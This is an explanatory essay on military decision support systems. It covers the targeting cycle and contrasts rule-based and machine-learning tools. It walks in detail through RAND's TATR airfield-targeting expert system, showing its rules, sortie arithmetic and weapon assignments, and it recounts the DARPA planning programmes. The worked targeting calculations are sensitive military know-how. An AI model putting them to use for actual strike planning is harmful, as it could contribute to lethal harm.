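# Military decision support: rule-based and machine-learning systems, and what the difference means for oversight

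## What a military decision support system does

A military decision support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations to help them make a decision, such as whether to bomb a bridge, which road a supply convoy should use, or which casualty a medic should treat first. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares these tools to car navigation software, which proposes a route and shows the traffic jams along it. Holland Michel maintains that the software only supports decisions, and that an officer who does exactly what the software proposes has still made the decision.

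The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, cited in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), distinguishes decision support systems, which need a person to act on their output, from autonomous weapons, whose software can connect data processing directly to the use of force. Harm from a mistaken identification is therefore indirect with a decision support system and direct with an autonomous weapon, according to the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as the standard one. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The definition doesn't require AI, and Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers even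 landmines.

A decision support system and an autonomous weapon can use the same software. A program that marks vehicles for an analyst could mark them for a missile if engineers connected it to a launcher. Whether weapons law also covers decision aids is a separate question, which lawyers took up late. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons.

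### From information to a strike

Militaries treat targeting as a cycle. A cycle can take weeks or months for a planned target but takes seconds in air defence. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that militaries can use software at every stage.

Analysts first have to build the target database, the stored records of places and objects that a military has classified as possible targets. They draw on satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and written reports, which are far too numerous to go through by hand. US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019. People watched such footage themselves until Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, introduced image-recognition software. Other programs search reports for a name, or combine sources, for example by using camera images to check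 whether an unusual radar return on a road is a truck or a tank. Network analysis programs count the calls between people, on the inference that a suspected fighter who receives far more calls than anyone else may be a leader or coordinator.

Planners next choose targets, asking which entries matter to the mission and whether the law permits an attack on them now. Software can rank the entries or simulate the effects of a strike, such as how far the loss of an airfield would cut the enemy's flights. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems that work at this step: Gospel, which proposes buildings and other infrastructure, and Lavender, which gives individual people a risk score. What outsiders know of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. No such output settles the legal question. Neil Davison of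 the ICRC, speaking at the session that Woodcock recorded, called such output only a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. A program may detect the outline of a tank, but whether soldiers may lawfully attack it at that moment depends on who is near it and what they are doing.

Once a target is chosen, planners match forces to it. They draw up candidate plans, called courses of action, that set out which units do what, where, when and with what means. Software proposes these plans or compares them by time, resources and expected losses. More specialized programs assign weapons to several targets at once, calculate the type and number of munitions an attack needs, and estimate the harm to civilians. In many militaries, planners must ask a higher commander for approval if the estimated civilian harm exceeds a set threshold. Speed is a large part of these tools' appeal. In one experiment cited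 in the ICRC study, a planning aid cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes.

Then someone issues the orders, with coordinates, timings and routes. Software can fill these in and transmit them, then watch for changes that should stop the attack, such as civilians entering the area. Israel says that a human operator approves every destructive action before Gospel's coordinates go to a weapon. Some newer products both give advice and transmit orders. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes demonstrations of assistants that run on language models, which are programs that generate text. The same assistant analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands straight to an uncrewed vehicle.

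Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries over into later steps. Holland Michel gives the example of a map that puts a civilian building in the wrong place, which can distort all later planning for that area. When programs pass their results directly to one another, fewer people have a chance to catch a mistake before a strike.

Much of this software supports tasks other than targeting. DEFCON AI markets a program that logisticians use to model supply disruptions and compare ways to resupply. Other tools look for early signs that a state is preparing for war. The US defence research agency DARPA funds In the Moment, a programme on decision aids for medical triage in emergencies. The US Air Force uses a system called PANDA to predict which equipment will need maintenance. Wood and colleagues warn that when an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its data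 is often lost too, so the records behind such predictions may leave out the worst failures.

How much a user should trust an output depends partly on how far it goes beyond the data. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish description, prediction and prescription (recommending an action). If a program describes a building wrongly, people at later stages may notice the error, but fewer people remain to catch a mistake when the program selects the action. Predictions also vary widely. A missile's point of impact follows from ballistics, whereas an uprising follows from human choices that nobody fully observes, and Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to give extra scrutiny to forecasts that depend on such choices.

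### Written rules and fitted parameters

Developers can build any of these tools in two ways. They can write the rules themselves, such as "if a vehicle has a launch tube and more than three axles, report a missile launcher." Such software is rule-based, and is called an "expert system" when the rules come from interviews with specialists. Alternatively, developers can collect thousands of labelled pictures, some showing launchers and some not, and produce a learned model by running a training procedure that adjusts the numerical parameters of a general formula until its outputs match the labels. Nobody wrote down the model's criterion for a launcher, which is spread across what may be millions of parameters.

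Wood and colleagues date military decision support to the 1970s, when it relied on complex decision trees, and describe a recent shift from writing rules towards training on data. Rules are still in use, however. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that combines satellite, radar and other feeds, uses learned models to detect objects, and Palantir says it also lets users write their own rules for when the system should send an alert.

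### Three properties that come apart

Descriptions of the two methods often include other distinctions. The ICRC study contrasts "deterministic (rule-based)" software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with machine learning, which it calls non-deterministic, probabilistic or stochastic. This wording combines three properties that vary independently.

The software computes an output y = f(x, θ, r), where x is the input, θ is everything fixed before use (rules, thresholds, parameters), and r is any random draw the program makes while it runs. Systems can differ in whether people or training data set θ, whether y is a probability or only a verdict, and whether r can make the same x give a different y.

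| Military example | Who set the decision rule | Output | Same output for the same input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when a ship enters a zone that a user has drawn | People | Flat verdict | Yes |
| Calculation of the chance that a weapon destroys a target | People | Graded probability | Yes |
| Combat simulation that decides each shot by a random draw | People | Graded: share of runs won | Not exactly |
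| Image detector with fixed parameters that displays its score | Training data | Graded score | Yes |
| The same detector, displaying only objects above a cut-off | Training data for the score, people for the cut-off | Flat verdict | Yes |
| Language model that drafts a course of action | Mostly training data | Text, usually with no probability attached | Usually not |

The weapon calculation shows how a rule-based system handles probabilities. Suppose specialists have written the rule "if the target is a parked aircraft and the weapon is missile A, use a kill probability of 0.6". Under a second rule, for salvos, n missiles destroy the target with probability 1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ if the shots are independent. Two missiles give 0.84 and three give about 0.94. People wrote every part of this calculation, and the program always returns 0.84 for two missiles, even though the aircraft may survive. Collateral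 damage tools work in a similar way. A user enters the weapon, the type of target and the distance to civilians, and the tool returns a score.

Rule-based systems can also include randomness. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) classifies agent-based combat simulations, in which many simulated units each follow their own instructions, as rule-based models. These simulations commonly use random draws to determine hits and misses, and users run them many times to get a range of outcomes.

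A learned model can be fully deterministic. Once training ends and its parameters are fixed, an image detector applies a fixed series of multiplications and additions to the pixel values. If it receives the same frame of drone video twice, it returns the same score both times, say 0.83. Parallel processors sometimes add numbers in a different order, which alters the last decimal places, but engineers can prevent this. Retraining changes the parameters and may change the score, just as editing a rule may change the output of a rule-based system.

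Holland Michel warns of different outputs for "the same or similar inputs". With inputs that are only similar, this can happen without any randomness in the calculation. A slightly different camera angle, for example, might change the detector's output from 0.83 to 0.40. Making the software deterministic would not solve this problem, because nobody wrote the detector's criterion and nobody can easily read it off the parameters.

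Graded scores also tend to become yes-or-no verdicts before anyone acts on them. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, scored people in Pakistan from their phone records to find suspected couriers for terrorist groups. Lavender ranks people by risk score, and those ranked highest go forward for possible lethal action. Someone has to choose the cut-off, which is a written rule applied to a learned score. An analyst who receives only a list of names cannot tell a marginal case from a strong one. With language models, the grading is lost even earlier. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the program usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the officer reads a fluent paragraph that shows none of them. Operators can turn off the random draw, which makes the text more repeatable but no more accurate.

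### Three tasks of oversight

Oversight of decision support consists of testing, human review, and accountability. Testers try to find out where the software fails before anyone depends on it. During use, a person reviews the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them. Accountability means that investigators can later reconstruct what happened and establish who is responsible for it.

The three properties affect these tasks differently. A tester can read a decision rule that people wrote, and an investigator can ask who approved it. When the rule comes from training, both have to infer it from the model's behaviour. A reviewer can weigh a graded output against other evidence if the interface displays it. Repeatability matters most to investigators. They can rerun a deterministic program on the stored input, but for any other program they need a record of the random draws or of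 the output.

The ICRC says that, beyond having a person present, users should be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and have time to deliberate. It holds that they and their commanders remain responsible for the legal judgement. It also warns that machine learning creates errors that nobody can anticipate in testing. This warning applies to a deterministic detector as much as to a language model, because both learn their criteria from data.

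### What the word "AI" covers

Wood and colleagues argue that policymakers should, as far as possible, stop talking about "AI". They compare a face-recognition service, which may be biased or produce false matches, with a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian radio traffic, which is more likely to misread a local expression. A logistics optimiser raises different problems again. Wood and colleagues think rules for "military AI" as a whole would fit none of these systems well and could prove unworkable.

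Their case is stronger than they make it, because the term "AI" has no stable boundary. The definition they adopt requires a system to learn from data, yet they later count hand-written symbolic software as AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues reserve the term for data-driven techniques and set older automated systems aside. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) treats expert systems as an older form of AI. A regulation on "AI-enabled" decision aids would therefore cover a hand-written targeting program under one definition and exempt it under another. Even a spreadsheet is a decision support system if it helps pick targets, so Gospel would still be one if it were only the glorified Excel sheet to which Israel has likened it in its defense.

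Wood and colleagues sort systems mainly by the job they do, so a tester cannot tell from a category such as "target recommendation" whether people or training data set the criterion. Some problems occur in decision aids both with and without AI. For example, Wood and colleagues link both kinds to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led a person to question it.

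## How a rule-based targeting aid works

In the early 1980s RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US military, wrote the Tactical Air Target Recommender (TATR), a program that recommended which enemy airfields to bomb. *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) includes samples of the program's rules, tables from its database and a long session with a user. Outsiders can therefore check much of the program line by line, which they can't do with Gospel or Lavender. TATR was a prototype that covered four enemy airfields, used made-up figures for aircraft performance and had no connection to the Air Force's own databases. Militaries did use other rule-based aids in real operations.

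TATR was meant for "targeteers", the Air Force officers who pick the next day's targets and work out how many aircraft and which munitions each attack needs. It did not cover the next steps, in which other staff assign units and write the orders.

### From interviews to rules

RAND wanted its targeting aid to make up for a shortage of experience. Expert targeteers were scattered in peacetime, and the officers planning the first days of a large war might never have chosen targets on that scale. *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting* (Callero, Gorlin and colleagues, 1981) reported that no standard approach to targeting existed, so RAND had no manual to copy.

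The researchers interviewed experienced targeteers at length and wrote down their rules of thumb. They then made the rules precise and went back to the targeteers to correct them. Once everyone agreed well enough, RAND programmed the rules and let selected targeteers try the program, which led to further changes.

The rules changed a lot during development. *TATR* (Callero, Jamison and Waterman, 1982) describes an earlier version that gave each airfield a threat score. For every type of aircraft based there, the program multiplied the number of aircraft, their relative value, a distance factor and the airfield's operational status, then added up the products. To compare attacks, it divided the score by the number of aircraft each attack would need. An airfield called Mirow scored 2,088, and attacking its munitions sites would take three aircraft, so that option got 2,088 / 3 = 696.

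Other targeteers who reviewed this approach generally agreed with it, but the RAND team thought the formulas were probably too simple for real situations. The team also worried that it might be overstating anyone's ability to put valid numbers on enemy operations, and noted that practising targeteers still relied on qualitative judgement. In the 1984 version, the team dropped the threat score and ranked airfields by how many enemy flights an attack would prevent. Targeteers had helped to write both versions, and both were readable, but the versions used different criteria to rank airfields. Neither report measures whether TATR's plans were better than those of unaided targeteers.

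### The knowledge base and the inference engine

A rule-based system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and the facts of the case. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules' conditions with the facts. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the rule "fires" and the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, where it may satisfy the conditions of another rule. This continues until no more rules fire. The engine contains nothing about airfields, so in principle it could run a medical knowledge base just as well.

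RAND wrote TATR's rules in its own programming language, ROSIE (Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise). ROSIE resembles English so that officers who couldn't program could check the rules. Programmers group the rules into sets that run as procedures, which makes execution more orderly than a free search for matching rules.

The facts are just as readable. One entry is "Let the ceiling at Afld #1 be 4500 feet", and each airfield usually has 80 or more entries, on subjects such as aircraft types, fuel tanks, ammunition bunkers and weather. Users updated the entries from intelligence reports. If no report came in after a planned attack, TATR treated the attack as having gone to plan and done the expected damage.

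One set of rules rates the aircraft at an airfield as a target. If more than 25 per cent are in the open, the rating is excellent. Above 20 per cent it is very good, above 15 per cent good, and otherwise "unrecommended". Another set screens weapons. It rules out F-16s for any airfield more than 400 miles from their home base. It classes the weather as poor if the cloud ceiling is below 3,500 feet or visibility is below 3 miles. Against hardened maintenance shelters, it permits F-16s in good weather and replaces them with F-111s in poor weather.

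Anyone can apply these rules by hand. Airfield 1 is 200 nautical miles away, with a 4,500-foot ceiling and 5 miles of visibility, so the weather counts as good and F-16s may attack the shelters. TATR's printed plan includes eight F-16s. If the ceiling dropped to 3,000 feet, they would have to be removed from the plan.

RAND also sorted the rules by who was allowed to change them. A policy file held orders from higher command, such as rules of engagement and political limits, while a user file held settings that targeteers could adjust freely, such as the desired level of damage. However, only procedure protected the policy file, because a menu option let any user edit every rule in the program, with a warning that they must know how to edit files in ROSIE. Any user who knew some ROSIE could therefore rewrite a rule of engagement in TATR, and an officer who didn't might be able to read the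 rule but not correct it.

### How TATR ranked airfields

TATR began by rating 13 kinds of target element at each airfield, such as fuel tanks, runways and ammunition bunkers. For every element rated good or better, it used probability tables to calculate how many aircraft of each permitted type would be needed to achieve the desired damage, which was 70 per cent unless the user changed it. It then chose the option with the lowest expected losses.

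Next it estimated how many sorties (single flights by single aircraft) the airfield could launch before and after the attack. Each resource can support a certain number of sorties, and the scarcest one sets the total:

sorties = min(aircraft limit, munitions limit, fuel limit, maintenance limit, …)

In RAND's example, an airfield has enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, fuel for 100 and maintenance for 150. Fuel therefore limits it to 100 sorties. Destroying a tenth of the munitions would not reduce that number, because the remainder would still support 108.

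TATR ranked airfields by how many sorties an attack would prevent, with the largest reductions first. In the printed session, airfield 1 could launch 640 sorties over two days before the attack and 238 after it, a reduction of 402. At airfield 3 the reduction was only 18. The program counted every sortie equally, whatever the type of aircraft, so Callero and colleagues point out that a targeteer may want to reorder the list. For example, 98 sorties from one airfield may be a bigger threat than 138 from another.

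### How a user changed the plan

The session also shows a user finding waste in TATR's recommendations. TATR had left airfield 2 off its list, and the user added it. The program proposed sending 14 aircraft against the ammunition bunkers, the fuel tanks and the area where crews load munitions onto planes, which would cut the airfield's sorties from 292 to 278. The user then asked about hitting only the loading area, which would take four aircraft and cut the same 14 sorties.

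TATR displayed the arithmetic behind this. The attack would destroy four enemy aircraft, and the loss of their flights accounted for the whole reduction in sorties. The airfield had over a thousand tons of ammunition to spare, so bombing the bunkers would not reduce sorties within two days. TATR had still rated the bunkers and the fuel tanks as excellent targets, because its rating rules covered more than sorties.

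At airfield 3 the user cut the attack from 24 aircraft to 11 and still prevented 18 sorties. At airfield 1 the user cut it from 24 aircraft to 16, accepting a drop in sorties prevented from 402 to 387. TATR recomputed the plan after each change. The user could make these changes because the program displayed its intermediate results and let the user test parts of a recommendation separately. Making them also took time, which a targeteer in a real war might not have.

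### A rule trace, step by step

The record of which rules fired, in what order, is called a rule trace. An invented program with four rules is small enough to show one in full:

- *Bottleneck rule:* if an airfield's fuel supports fewer daily flights than its aircraft could make, fuel is the bottleneck.
- *Tank rule:* if fuel is the bottleneck and the tanks are above ground, recommend the tanks, and expect to prevent half the flights that the fuel supports.
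- *Aircraft rule:* if fuel is not the bottleneck, recommend the parked aircraft, and expect to prevent a quarter of the flights they could make.
- *Ranking rule:* list the airfields that have a recommended target, with the most flights prevented first.

The facts cover two airfields:

| Airfield | Daily flights its aircraft could make | Daily flights its fuel supports | Fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
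| Alder | 100 | 80 | Above ground |
| Birch | 60 | 90 | Above ground |

The program produces this trace:

1. The bottleneck rule fired for Alder, because 80 is less than 100.
2. The tank rule fired for Alder, because fuel is the bottleneck and the tanks are above ground. Flights prevented: 80 / 2 = 40.
3. The aircraft rule fired for Birch, because 90 is not less than 60. Flights prevented: 60 / 4 = 15.
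4. The ranking rule put Alder first, because 40 is more than 15.

An officer can read the trace backwards to see why Alder comes first. Alder comes first because its figure is 40, that figure comes from the tank rule, and the tank rule applied because Alder has less fuel than its aircraft could use.

Suppose a supply train reaches Alder, so that its fuel now supports 120 flights, and nothing else changes. The bottleneck rule no longer fires for Alder, but the aircraft rule does, giving 100 / 4 = 25. Alder still ranks first, but the recommended target is now its parked aircraft.

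If an inspector instead keeps the original facts and changes one rule, so that an attack on tanks prevents only a tenth of the flights, Alder drops to 8 and Birch moves to the top. The inspector can also predict what this change will do at airfields that aren't in the table. The figure falls to a fifth of what it was wherever the tank rule applies, and stays the same everywhere else.

### How rules handle uncertainty

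Military reports are often doubtful or contradictory. Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat's *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis* proposed a program to help army intelligence analysts notice signs of an attack. Its sample report says that enemy engineers are repairing roads near the front. The report rates the certainty of each source from 0 to 100: 80 for imagery, 50 for a prisoner of war and 30 for refugees.

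The paper does not specify how to combine such numbers. One well-known method, certainty factors, comes from MYCIN, a medical program that Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed at Stanford in the 1970s. The factors run from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). According to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), they are physicians' estimates of how far a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis. If the evidence is itself doubtful, the program multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the evidence, so a rule with a factor of 0.7 and a condition that is 0.8 certain give the conclusion a factor of 0.56.

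When two pieces of evidence with factors *a* and *b* both support a conclusion, the combined factor is

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

For the road repairs, the evidence from imagery and the prisoner combines to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the refugees' evidence raises this to 0.93. If one piece of evidence counts against the conclusion, later versions of the method add the two factors and divide the sum by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. For example, factors of 0.8 and −0.5 give 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

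The formula for combining supporting evidence is the same one used to calculate the chance that at least one of two missiles destroys a target, and it also suits independent events. If the prisoner and the refugees are repeating the same rumour, the program counts it twice. A certainty of 0.93 also doesn't mean that 93 out of 100 such warnings come true. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that MYCIN's developers first used probability theory to define their numbers, then rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation. *Expert system technology for the military* also lists Dempster-Shafer theory and fuzzy set theory, which are quite different methods, so the certainty on an officer's screen depended partly on which method the developers chose.

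PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits, worked with odds. Its experts drew an inference network, in which propositions are linked to the evidence for them. Each link has two multipliers, one for when the evidence is present and one for when it is absent. Suppose the odds that a battery of guns will be effective against a target are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. An observer who can see where the shells land might multiply the odds by 12, making them 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The lack of an observer might multiply them by 0.2, making them 1 to 20, or just under 5 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

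The US Naval Research Laboratory adapted these networks for BATTLE, an aid that assigned Marine Corps weapons to targets. *Decision support system for fire support command and control* explains that BATTLE first used a network to calculate how effective each weapon would be against each target, and that it also allowed reasoning without probabilities. *An expert system for a resource allocation problem* describes a weapon-allocation program of the same design, with a network that a specialist built in advance. The program chose what to ask the user by weighing how important an answer would probably be against how hard it was to get.

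BATTLE then searched for the best overall allocation. Suppose a bridge and a depot are each worth 100 points. Gun A is expected to remove 90 points from the bridge or 80 from the depot, and gun B 70 from the bridge or 10 from the depot. Gun A is the better gun against the bridge, but sending it there leaves gun B to attack the depot, for a total of 100 points. Swapping the targets raises the total to 150. An officer who asks why the best gun for the bridge isn't firing at it won't find the answer in any single rule, because the assignment depends on comparing whole plans.

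JAYCOR's *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), a contractor's report on work for the laboratory, describes an alarm that its programmers added to BATTLE to stop the search after a set time and return the best plan found so far. With the alarm on, the same rules and facts could produce a different plan on a faster computer.

### Where the method breaks

Experts often can't say what they know. Kiremidjian and colleagues expected their intelligence officers to leave things out of interviews and to supply many details only when they saw the program make a mistake. The researchers planned to run the program on a case, show the errors to an expert, add new rules and repeat. This process can only fix gaps that a case happens to expose.

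Programming a rule of thumb can also make it more exact than the expert intended. TATR's rating is "very good" if 10 of an airfield's 40 aircraft are in the open and "excellent" if 11 are. The 1982 version had a sharper cut-off, treating a target as destroyed if the estimated chance of destruction was at least 70 per cent and as fully working otherwise. In the printed session, only two of three planned aircraft reached Mirow's munitions sites. This put the chance of destruction at 57 per cent, so TATR still listed the sites as fully operational. It listed fuel tanks at another airfield, which had a 75 per cent chance of destruction, as destroyed.

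Cases that nobody foresaw are a bigger problem. Suppose Alder's fuel tanks are underground. The bottleneck rule fires, but the tank rule doesn't because the tanks aren't above ground, and the aircraft rule doesn't because fuel is the bottleneck. Alder drops off the list, although it is the larger airfield. A person would notice the omission, but the program has no rule that checks for it. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a program works well on the cases its developers thought of and fails abruptly just outside them.

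Kiremidjian and colleagues acknowledge that a major conflict in Europe could create situations with no precedent, and that analysts would then depend on expert guesses about new weapons and hypothetical tactics. One of their sample rules lists nine signs, including decontamination equipment and favourable winds, and gives a 50 per cent probability that the enemy will use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons within 24 hours. They cite no record of past cases to support that figure.

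Rules also depend on the categories that people enter. If an analyst records a town's fuel depot as part of Alder airfield, the tank rule still fires and the trace shows no error. BATTLE relied on its users even more. In a sample session, the user describes a target as half one kind of artillery and half another, and gives it a value of 65. That value is perhaps the most important judgement in the allocation, yet the user enters it only as a number. Investigators may be able to find a false entry afterwards with the help of the trace, but the officer gets no warning from it beforehand.

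### Can anyone read a thousand rules?

Supporters of rule-based systems often call them transparent, and for a single recommendation this is largely fair. A program may have a thousand rules, but perhaps ten fire in a given case, few enough for an officer to read. The 1982 version of TATR let users set the level of explanation from 1 to 10. It could also report why it had rejected an option, which an ordinary list of fired rules leaves out. For example, it excluded A-10 aircraft from an attack on Falkenberg airfield, which the database lists as 80 nautical miles away, and gave the reason that the distance exceeded 60 nautical miles.

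A trace does not show why the limit is 60, however. To address this, Kiremidjian and colleagues sensibly proposed storing each rule with its source and a list of the rules that might override it.

Predicting what a large rule base will do in new cases is much harder. Changing one rule can affect what others do, although Kiremidjian and colleagues claim that developers can add, delete or change rules "without affecting the rest" because rules never call each other directly. In their own example, one rule concludes that enemy artillery is "well forward and massed" if, among other conditions, the guns stand within a third of their maximum range behind the front line. A second rule uses that conclusion to predict more radio traffic and engineering work within two hours. If someone relaxes the limit from a third to a half, the program will issue more of these predictions, even though the second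 rule hasn't changed. More artillery-related radio traffic is also one of the conditions for the conclusion about artillery. If a programmer carelessly let the program treat predicted traffic as observed traffic, it would use its own prediction as evidence for the conclusion that produced it.

TATR has similar problems, even though it has far fewer rules than a working system would need. Its "very good" rule for aircraft in the open applies above 20 per cent, but the "excellent" rule comes first, so in practice the "very good" rule covers only shares between 20 and 25 per cent. Someone who read that rule alone would misunderstand it. Airfield 3 is a more serious case. There, 25 of 70 aircraft, or 36 per cent, stand in the open, so the printed rule should rate them an excellent target, but TATR's plan for the airfield doesn't include them. This is probably because the database lists the aircraft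 there as not vulnerable, while it lists every target in the printed plans as vulnerable. TATR calculates vulnerability using other rules, so someone reading only the aircraft rule could easily miss this.

Even the developers could misstate a rule when they put it into ordinary English. TATR's printed rule bars F-16s from airfields more than 400 miles from their home base. The accompanying explanation gives the limit as 400 nautical miles from the battle area, which is a different distance measured from a different place. A commander who approved the explanation would not have approved the rule that the program runs. An advantage of written rules is that people can find such mismatches, but only if they compare each rule with its explanation.

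Some hand-written programs were also hard to follow because of their equations. The laboratory's Marine Artillery Consultant, an aid that later contributed to BATTLE, used tables drawn from interviews with Marines and from a munitions manual. People could read and edit every table, but the tables fed equations full of exponents, and JAYCOR admits that some of the program's behaviour was "non-intuitive". When programmers switched to a new equation, they left in old table values between 0 and 1, but the new equation needed values somewhat above 1, typically up to about 10. One exponent then always came out above 80 and the program gave wildly varying answers, though nothing in the tables would have looked wrong to a Marine.

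These difficulties grow faster than the number of rules. Four rules form 6 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. At a minute per pair, checking them all would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and would still miss conflicts that appear only when three or more rules combine. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, and software can find many of the related pairs, but it can only report that two rules conflict. Someone who understands targeting still has to decide which rule should take precedence, and the targeteer who supplied a rule may have left the service years earlier.

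## What rule-based systems did in service

TATR stayed a prototype, which was normal for a military expert system in the 1980s. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, reported that most such programs existed only as prototypes, and quoted an Army general who said of the field in late 1985, "It hasn't done anything for us yet." DARPA had begun Strategic Computing in 1983 to put machine intelligence to military use, and the programme had cost over $1 billion by 1993. Some of its planning aids went into daily use, but its adviser for fighter pilots never did.

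### What DARPA promised

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted the programme to pay for general advances in computing and let the applications follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to start from specific military products. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) explains that Cooper's approach won because Congress would fund the programme only if it had concrete objectives and milestones. DARPA promised the Air Force a Pilot's Associate, the Navy a battle management system and the Army a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle. Expert systems were to do the reasoning in all three.

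The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's civilian science advisers, liked the plan, but its *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) also showed how far the technology had to go. A laboratory demonstration had about 100 rules and could take a day to respond. A life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and a response within a second. The board warned that obtaining the rules might cost more than everything else combined, and its members couldn't agree on how soon any of the applications would work.

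### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was meant to be a "virtual crew member" for a fighter pilot. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess the situation outside, choose tactics and communicate with the pilot. Lockheed led work on a version for air combat and McDonnell on one for attacking ground targets. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter.

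Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, so a calculation that a pilot needed within ten seconds would have taken a minute. According to a history of the programme by the Good Science Project, this didn't worry the developers much, because they hadn't used the fastest machines available and expected parallel computers to close the gap within a few years.

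They were roughly right about the computers, but other problems proved harder. Each of the five expert systems had its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers added a "plan and goal graph", which helped the program infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. They had less success with the enemy, because the program couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres and accurately predict where the aircraft involved would end up.

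By about 1991 it was clear that the Air Force would not field the system. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who ran the project for the Air Force, wrote that year that it had often needed technology that didn't exist, such as methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling pilots. They added that nobody had good techniques for verifying such a knowledge-based system. Although people had written every rule in the program, its engineers didn't know how to show that it was fit to fly.

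### Battle management at Pearl Harbor

The Navy's developers had an easier problem and a much better place to work on it. In 1985 they installed their computers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, in a room near the operations centre. The room received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried the software there and told the developers what was wrong with it.

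The first expert system, for force requirements, arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the software could do some tasks in as little as 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, and the Navy was using it to help monitor ships in the Pacific. This is better evidence than most claims about military software because it comes from real data at the place of use. However, the 90-minute figure is a best case and measures only time. The Good Science Project does not compare the resulting plans with those officers would have made by hand.

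A related system went to sea for testing in early 1986. It couldn't run in real time either, but the Navy found it useful in exercises, perhaps because a staff planning a fleet's movements can wait longer for an answer than a pilot in a dogfight can. Most of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who helped build it had no security clearances. They developed it on made-up data, gave the Navy a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had performed.

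### DART and the planners that lasted

DARPA kept funding planning software after Strategic Computing, in a joint initiative with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. The initiative's best-known product was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. People decided what to send to a war and wrote the transport plans, and DART checked whether the plans were feasible, for example whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time.

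US Transportation Command was one of DART's main users when American forces moved to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Fikes and Garvey (2020) write that DART cut feasibility estimates from four days to hours, producing "significant savings" during the war against Iraq. Their source for the times is DARPA, which paid for the tool. The faster checks are easy to believe, since computers are good at comparing a long list of cargo with a long list of ships. But Fikes and Garvey give no figure for the savings and don't say whether they mean money, staff time or shipping, so how much the faster checks were worth is an open question. They also call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI, though that depends on how one counts the Navy's program at Pearl Harbor.

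Several other planning aids from this initiative, or from a later DARPA programme that it inspired, went into use:

| Planning aid | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel Allocator | Assigned Air Force transport aircraft and crews to missions | The Air Force used it for airlift scheduling |
| Air Campaign Planning Tool | Led planners through the steps of an air campaign and pointed out missing parts | Planners used it for no-fly zones after the Gulf War |
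| SOFTools | Let special operations teams lay plans on a timeline and find conflicts | Teams used it for several years, and studies found that it cut planning time to a quarter |

The Barrel Allocator is a good example of why these tools lasted. Commanders usually asked for more flights than the aircraft could make, so no schedule satisfied every request. A human planner might know that one deadline didn't really matter, even though nobody had written that into the program. The planner could relax the deadline, have the program search for a new schedule and compare the results.

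A scheduler works mostly with facts about its own side, such as how many aircraft are serviceable and how far they can fly. The Pilot's Associate had to work out within seconds what an enemy was doing, using imperfect sensor data. This difference is probably the main reason planning aids did better than battlefield advisers. It also helps that a bad schedule is fairly easy to spot before anyone acts on it.

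DARPA started a larger air-planning programme in 1996 and another in 2003. Demonstrations of the first went well, but Fikes and Garvey report that most of its results never reached the Air Force, because the Air Force would have had to modify or replace too many existing systems. The second never entered service, for much the same reason.

### Why the funding fell

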